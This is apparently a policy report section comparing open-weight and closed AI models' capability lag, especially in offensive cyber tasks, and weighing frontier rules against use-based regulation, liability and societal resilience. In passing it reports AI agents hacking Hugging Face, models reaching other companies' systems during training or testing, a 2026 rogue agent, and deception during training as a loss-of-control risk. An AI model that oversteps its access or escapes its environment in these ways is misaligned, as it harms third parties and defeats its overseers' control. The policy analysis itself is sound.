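Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. On average, the open-weight model was statistically level with the best closed model from four months earlier. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. Between January 2023 and October 2025 the average lag was three months, so the closed models' lead has grown slightly.

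The true gap is probably wider, because leading companies don't release all their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, although some outside hosts may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Doubling Epoch's figure gives eight months. CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the best American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

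The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trail the best closed models in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require a security expert, and simulated networks that a model had to break into by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as the best closed models of February. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than a seven-month-old closed model that had never been the best available, so its lag there was longer than the 4-to-7-month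 range suggests.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on cyber skills and one from December 2025 overall. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months in offensive cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of the offensive cyber tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, the best open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

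The gap varies a lot between skills. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives in a test of attacks on simulated company networks, while an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a security company's test in which two Chinese models matched or beat five closed ones at exploiting planted flaws in web applications. That test left out Anthropic's models and ran every model inside the company's own software.

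Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models on the hardest work. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, performed significantly below the newest closed models. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep says that no open-weight model was close to Anthropic's Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack.

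### The falling cost of a given capability

Open-weight models can match last year's leaders with less training compute because methods and data keep improving. Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how much less. The table pairs four closed models with later open-weight models that scored at least as well on Epoch AI's index, except for the one paired with GPT-5, which came within two points.

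| Closed model | Training FLOP | Later open-weight model | Training FLOP | Months between | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 21 | 6-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3 | 8-fold |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 | 11-fold |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 | 86-fold |

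The GPT-4 comparison implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls almost threefold a year. The actual decline was probably faster, since DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4. The other pairs are too close in time to measure progress in methods. They mainly show that some companies used far more compute than others needed soon afterward for a similar score, and the later companies may have needed less partly because they copied. Epoch also labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

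Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a much larger claim by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who likened having a model reason before answering to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. That gain comes largely from using more inference compute, so it lowers the cost of training a capable model more than the cost of running one.

Every open-weight model in the table falls below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 17 times as much compute to reach the American threshold. The European Commission could still designate such a model individually, but American officials would have no equivalent power under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. If the compute required for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take only 10^25 about two years later.

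### Developers in other countries

A country can enforce its laws against a foreign developer only through the developer's local assets, customers or suppliers. A Chinese developer that sells access to a hosted model in Europe could lose its customers there, which gives the European Commission some leverage when it asks for information. An American court could order a foreign company to stop serving American customers. Neither the Commission nor the court could send inspectors to China to see how the developer trains its models or uses them internally.

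Publishing the weights removes most of this leverage. The developer may have no paying customers in the country, and a ban on its services would leave every downloaded copy working. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, restrictions on advanced chips might slow the next Chinese model but would not affect weights that have already been published.

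American companies already use these models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a congressional report on the subject, which drew on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the figure leaves out everyone who runs the models on private hardware.

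A government could require domestic companies that host foreign models to screen requests, much as the leading developers do. That would help against attackers who rent access to a hosted model but miss anyone who runs the model privately. Current American policy does less. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. The ban might protect agencies from faults in the models, but it would not stop criminals from using the models to attack those agencies.

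### Specialised biological models

Narrow biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can predict or generate sequences with particular properties. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left them out of their definition of frontier AI. Biden's revoked executive order set a separate threshold for them of 10^23 operations, but no law or bill now includes it.

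That threshold, 10^23 FLOP, was a thousandth of the usual American one. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that much compute would cost about $70,000, and about 29 H100 chips could supply it in 100 days. A university laboratory or a small company could afford that, so there are far more than a handful of possible developers. Compute is also a poor measure of the danger, because one model could be trained on data about harmless enzymes and another, using the same amount of compute, on data about human viruses.

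Rules on the leading AI companies may give no warning of dangerous specialised biology models. An open-weight chatbot usually follows a closed one with similar abilities, but a biology laboratory could build the first model with a particular dangerous skill. It is unclear how much risk this adds. A specialised model only proposes a design, so it would probably help trained scientists more than beginners.

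General-purpose agents already do well at tasks that combine biology with software, and they could make specialised biology tools useful to more people by operating the tools for them. Frontier rules can address part of this risk by requiring covered developers to test their agents with such tools as well as alone. The rules can't require this testing for open-weight agents they don't cover.

### Building on other companies' models

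Many companies improve a model they did not train. According to Uren, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere would have had to add about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times the compute of the original run, to bring the total to the American threshold. In the EU, it would become the legal provider of a new model after adding about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

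Post-training can add dangerous skills long before either point. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and promoted its new cyber capabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both models have the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai was improving its own model, but it had released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets others modify it. Another company with enough data, skill and computing power could have tried the same thing.

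A company can also combine models without training a large one. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, claims that its Fugu Ultra system, which coordinates several models, rivals Anthropic's best on leading benchmarks, according to SC Media. In Semgrep's tests, software that directed a model to the right parts of a program made more difference than the choice of model. A rule based only on training compute measures each model separately, so it misses the combined system. A covered developer can still screen requests that the system sends to the developer's hosted model, but a system built entirely from open-weight models has no such checkpoint.

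In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can therefore copy skills without paying for all the experiments that produced them, and need not copy the original's safeguards. The company hosting the stronger model can close the accounts involved, but a determined customer can get around such bans, as other misusers do.

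A model distilled from a stronger model's outputs may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyber exploits. The stronger model may have refused to write exploits, leaving few examples to learn from. If so, the safeguards on hosted models slow down imitators as well as attackers, at least in the most dangerous subjects.

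Lawmakers have begun to address modified models. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk. Each review could take 30 days and be extended by another 30. This requirement could work for a known domestic company, but somebody who anonymously modifies published weights is unlikely to submit the modified model for review.

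### What a few months' warning is worth

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a covered developer's model, and the developer finds it in tests two months before release. If the lag measured by AISI holds, events would follow roughly this order:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| −2 | The developer finds the capability and tells the government |
| 0 | The developer releases the model with safeguards, or only to trusted defenders |
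| 4 to 7 | An uncovered developer publishes the weights of a model that matches it |
| By about 12 | A model with similar abilities runs on consumer hardware |

The last row uses a finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough to run on consumer chips match frontier performance within a year. In this example, the government has six to nine months of warning, four to seven of them after release. It has that time because the leading developers are technically ahead, and it would have it without any law. Legal duties make the developer more likely to look for the danger, report it and restrict access while others prepare.

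The interval can be valuable in cybersecurity. According to a summary of a paper reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American firms that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 each disclosed about 36 extra software flaws a month, compared with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. At that rate, the 13 firms would disclose 1,900 to 3,300 extra flaws in four to seven months. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was about a third as big, which would mean roughly 600 to 1,100 extra flaws over the same period. Anthropic chose the firms, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of firms it chose rather than their access to the model.

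After finding a flaw, defenders also have to fix it and get the update to users. In an October test that Epoch AI lists, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to locate the flaws and build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A head start therefore helps defenders less if companies take weeks to deliver updates or customers take months to install them.

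The same interval would help defenders less in biology, since new vaccines and treatments usually take longer to develop than a software update. The interval may also differ in length, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models, so an open-weight model that catches up may have weaker safeguards even before anyone removes them.

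Several things could lengthen the interval:

- Follow-on developers could delay publishing their weights. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).
- Governments could restrict the chips that those developers need. Lau and colleagues report a push in Congress for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill.
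- The leading developers could detect and block more distillation.

The interval would disappear for anyone who stole the leader's weights, and for everyone if the leader published them. Faster progress in methods would shorten it. If the government makes the leader wait a month before release while a rival the rules don't cover keeps working, the time between the two releases shrinks by a month. The government still has the same amount of warning, counted from the day the leader found the danger, but defenders who need the model itself have less time to use it before the rival's release.

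Open-weight models may also take longer to catch up after a big advance. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat an advance that large, and Anthropic expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months. The tests published by November measure things too different to show whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview.

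### The proliferation objection and its reply

Critics can object that rules for a few companies are pointless if many others soon have the same capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such rules would still be necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, because the most advanced systems would pose distinct risks. Some of those risks would be new, such as sophisticated deception during training. Others would be familiar but greater, because a more capable agent can do more of the work of making a weapon. Society would probably also rely on the most advanced systems to defend against weaker ones.

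The reply shows why the leaders need attention, but it doesn't remove the danger from older capabilities. Suppose a capability creates the same amount of risk every month once it exists, and open-weight models match it after four to seven months. The leaders are then the only source of that risk for 17% to 29% of the first two years. If each new generation is far more dangerous than the last, most of the risk lies in the newest models, and frontier rules cover a much larger share of it. This assumption fits loss of control better. Frontier rules cover a small share if a fixed level of skill is enough for a catastrophe and later improvements add little, which may fit some kinds of biological misuse.

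Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer for systems behind the frontier. They tentatively suggest that if only a manageable number of companies could build a particular kind of dangerous system, a legislature could write a second set of company-based rules for them. But they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models could cover more systems, but would probably fail without close cooperation between countries.

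### Would lower thresholds close the gaps?

A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would include all the open-weight models in the compute table. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a run of that size costs about $2.1 million. If its developer also had to spend $20 million a year on compliance, as in the illustrative budget for a large company, a year of compliance would cost almost ten times as much as the run. A hundred such companies would spend $2 billion a year in total, compared with $100 million for the five leading US developers, so the low-cost argument for frontier rules would no longer hold.

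The threshold would also have to keep falling to cover the same capability. If it fell threefold each year, it would reach 10^23 FLOP in a little over three years, a level that hundreds of models had already passed by May 2025. Most of the strongest open-weight models would still fall outside the rules because their developers are in China. Smaller domestic companies would bear most of the burden, although they are not the main source of the problem.

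Requiring a licence to publish weights could also raise free-speech problems in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including constitutional protections in any licensing system.

Lighter duties, such as registration and short incident reports, would be cheap enough to apply to smaller developers. A separate low threshold for biological models could work similarly, with heavier duties only for models trained on data about dangerous pathogens. Governments can also test the leading open-weight models, wherever they come from, without the developer's cooperation. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so most of the expense would be staff. A published model cannot be recalled, but defenders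 would learn from the tests which attacks had become available to everyone.

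## What other approaches are there, and do they replace this one?

The main alternatives to rules for frontier developers are regulating how people use AI, making companies pay for the harm their systems cause, and strengthening society's defences against attacks and accidents. None fully replaces frontier rules. The threat of a lawsuit deters companies least when the possible damage is greatest. Stronger defences probably offer the most lasting protection against misuse, because they work no matter who built the model, but neither they nor rules on use do much about a dangerous system that a developer is still training or using internally.

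### Rules on uses

Under use-based regulation, a company's duties depend on what it does with AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing insurance claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Texas's HB 1709 as an example. Texas legislators seriously considered the bill until mid-March 2025, and proposals with the same basic framework have appeared in at least a dozen states. The bill was a kind of civil rights law aimed at unlawful discrimination by AI systems. *H.B. No. 1709* (Capriglione) applied to any system that is a "substantial factor" in decisions about access to jobs, housing, health care, insurance or similar services.

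Companies that used such a system would have had to write an impact assessment every year, adopt a policy for managing the risks, and tell consumers which factors the system would take into account. The bill would also have placed duties on developers and distributors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad, which affects who gets the chance to apply. The business might need an impact assessment and a risk management plan just to post the ad. They think the same could be true if the business used a language model to help draft the job description, unless a court was willing to reject that reading of the law as absurd.

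The example overstates the problem. As introduced, the bill exempted small businesses as defined by the US Small Business Administration, an exemption Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. Capriglione also defined a substantial factor as one that weighs more heavily than any other, and help with wording would hardly outweigh every other factor. The example works better for a company too large for the exemption. If choosing who sees an advertisement counts as a separate decision, the platform's algorithm may well be the main factor in it.

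Even a modest duty becomes expensive when it applies to so many companies. If 10,000 companies each spent $10,000 a year on assessments, the total would be $100 million, as much as the illustrative compliance bill for all five leading US developers. With 100,000 companies, the total would be $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect indirect effects. Some companies might avoid AI because they can't answer technical questions about it, and in others senior managers might take over every decision about where to use it. That would slow the decentralised experimentation that, according to the researcher Jeffrey Ding, usually benefits new general-purpose technologies.

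Texas rejected a version of its AI bill that included impact assessments and risk policies, according to Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, which compares the risk policies with a law that Colorado passed in 2024. The Texas law that took effect in January 2026 focuses mainly on certain discriminatory, harmful and manipulative uses of AI, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

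The case for regulating uses is that harm often depends on facts that only the deployer, the organisation using the system, can see. A developer doesn't know whether a bank has customised its model with biased lending records, or whether a clinic lets staff overrule the model's advice. HB 1709 would have made deployers write assessments covering this kind of information, including the context in which they used a system and how they monitored it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such assessments could be reasonable for a bank or insurer that uses AI to decide on loans or claims. Context also matters for some catastrophic risks. An electricity company knows which controls its AI agent can operate, and a rule could require a person's approval before the agent shuts down a substation.

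Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that organisations already tend to impose such controls. They say a system has to work well in less critical tasks before organisations trust it with important decisions, and one that took instructions too literally would fail early. That may be true of hospitals and banks, but in most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, models reached other companies' systems during training or testing, where no customer had decided how far to trust them.

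Rules on uses also do little about deliberate misuse, since terrorists would not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day. Fraud is already illegal, so the police would have to respond to each case, while the developer, who might have prevented many of them at once, would have little or no duty to act.

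### Making companies pay for harm

Under liability law, anyone who carelessly injures a person or damages property may have to pay for it, whether they are a leading developer, a start-up or a hospital. A legislature therefore does not need to set a compute threshold or list the companies covered, and courts can adapt the law as new kinds of harm appear. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to take precautions, and they can choose the cheapest ones that work.

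Regulation tries to prevent harm, while courts usually order payment afterward. No payment can undo mass deaths, so liability has to work mainly by deterrence. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the danger would justify on safety. If victims could trace the harm to the developer only half the time, the expected bill would fall to $25 million.

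Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to sell it. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left manufacturers of vaccines and aircraft, among others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to find any. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money courts award, compared with 85% under the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

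The culprit is hardest to trace in cases of misuse. An attacker may combine several models or run altered open weights that keep no records, and an attacker the police do catch may have no money. Victims then have a reason to sue whoever is richest. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company's use of Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm.

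Liability works better for loss of control, provided the developer can pay for the damage. More than a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Ball wrote that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if one of its models escaped a test environment and began defrauding strangers. But Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, doubts that lawsuits would restrain a developer that believes it is about to transform the world, because such a developer may not expect today's courts to have final authority.

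### Private standards bodies

Ball opposes making developers liable for customers' misuse, because providers of electricity and telephone services do not face such liability. He would instead use the threat of lawsuits to draw developers into a voluntary system:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses several private standards bodies, each independent of the industry.
2. A developer chooses one of them, meets its safety and security standards, and undergoes a yearly audit.
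3. In return, victims cannot sue the developer for negligence when someone else misuses its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards or behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

A developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of AI, including harm from an internal model that escapes. Ball hopes that competition between the bodies would keep compliance costs down and encourage new ways of checking models. However, developers might all choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax body, but with so few leading developers, the commission might hesitate to punish several of them at once for one company's failure.

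Leicht objects that a developer could opt out just before it released its most worrying system, and that private bodies would have little power to stop it. The government would therefore still need its own experts, but it might lose that expertise while private bodies did the daily work. The proposal also gives certified developers less financial reason to exceed the standards. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

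The proposal relies on liability, but it is closer to a version of the few-actors approach than an alternative to it. Like the proposal, the FRONTIER Act uses licensed private verifiers, but the very largest developers it covers could not opt out.

### Defences that work whoever built the model

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to limits on what AI systems can do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm, and remedying the later damage. For example, if scammers sent a flood of AI-written emails, police could pursue the scammers, email providers could block the messages, and banks could refund the victims.

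An attacker who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy pieces of DNA. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and investigates or refuses suspicious orders. These checks apply whether the attacker got help from a frontier model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening can fail if the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen, splits the order among several suppliers, or uses a sequence too unfamiliar to match any of the known dangerous ones.

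There is little evidence on how many suppliers screen their orders, or how well. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, included rules on synthesis screening. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were still calling for better screening in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), but they gave no figures for its use.

Software patching works similarly, because an attacker can't use a repaired flaw, whichever model found it. Adoption is again uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that lack adequate defences.

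Defenders can use AI themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the July attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company then used a Chinese model to fight the attack because the guardrails on American models hindered its response. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that even a specialist AI company was not fully prepared. One company's experience is little evidence of how widely others use such tools, but it shows that safeguards against attackers can also hinder defenders.

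### The case for resilience, and the problem of time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers depends on a single chokepoint. One cheaper training method could defeat the strategy, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences. A resilience approach spreads protection across many organisations, so a single failure matters less.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is cybersecurity. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage. The response was for software companies to pay people to report flaws, test programs automatically and improve their patching, rather than to restrict access to computers. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found flaws on a scale no human can match, yet defenders still gained an advantage, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor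 acknowledge that the transition was painful (at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites) and that AI could upset the balance again.

They blame slow progress on the number of people who have to act. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations have to improve their security. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and most of the cost falls on those companies. The small number of developers therefore makes frontier rules politically tempting as well as easier to administer, even where other measures would do more good.

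The main reply is that defences take time to build. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that nobody can keep an AI capability scarce for long. She calls the period before it spreads an "adaptation buffer", which governments could use to train infrastructure operators, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. But if a hospital network needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems and gets nine months' warning, it will be exposed for nine months. Better forecasts would let it start earlier.

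Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic and expect many defences against misaligned AI to lie outside the AI system. Well-protected networks would slow a rogue agent of the kind seen in 2026, but they might not stop a much more capable one.

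### Complements and conflicts

| Approach | Whom it reaches | Who mainly pays | Catastrophic risks it covers best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier rules | About five to a dozen developers | Those developers and their regulator | Loss of control at leading developers; misuse of models they host | Dangerous models from other developers |
| Rules on uses | Thousands of organisations that deploy AI | Those organisations | Accidents in critical services | Criminals, and AI in training or testing |
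| Liability | Anyone a victim can identify and sue | Companies that lose in court, and their insurers | Disasters small enough for the culprit to pay for | Ruinous damages and untraceable attackers |
| Resilience | DNA suppliers, software companies, infrastructure operators and others | Taxpayers and those organisations | Misuse, whoever built the model | Threats that arrive before the defences |

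Frontier rules and resilience complement each other. Defenders can learn from tests at the leading developers which attacks to prepare for, and stronger defences limit the damage when a developer's safeguards fail. Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures they would support however AI develops. They therefore disagree with supporters of SB 53 much less than their rejection of licences might suggest.

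Frontier rules can also make liability more effective. A court can compare a company's conduct with its published safety framework, and incident reports can help victims identify who was responsible. Rules on uses also work better when developers tell deployers about a system's known limitations, as HB 1709 would have required.

Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open-weight releases so that defenders have capable models, though they concede this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. But a government can't encourage a developer to publish a model's weights and also rely on that developer to control who uses the model. Giving vetted defenders early access is a partial compromise, but a small hospital is less likely to get it than a large bank.

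Governments rarely have to choose between frontier rules and resilience for budget reasons, because frontier rules cost far less. A grant of $100,000 to each of 6,000 hospitals would cost $600 million, six times the yearly amount that the June 2026 federal draft would have authorised for CAISI. Redirecting a year of that CAISI funding would cover only 1,000 of the hospitals.

Other approaches compete with frontier regulation for expertise and political attention. The biologists who can test a model for weapons-related knowledge are often the same people who could improve synthesis screening, and Congress may pass only one major AI bill in a session. A legislator who mainly fears losing control of AI should put frontier rules first. One who mainly fears a biological attack might achieve more by requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders, since that would also hinder attackers who use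 a foreign open-weight model or no AI at all.
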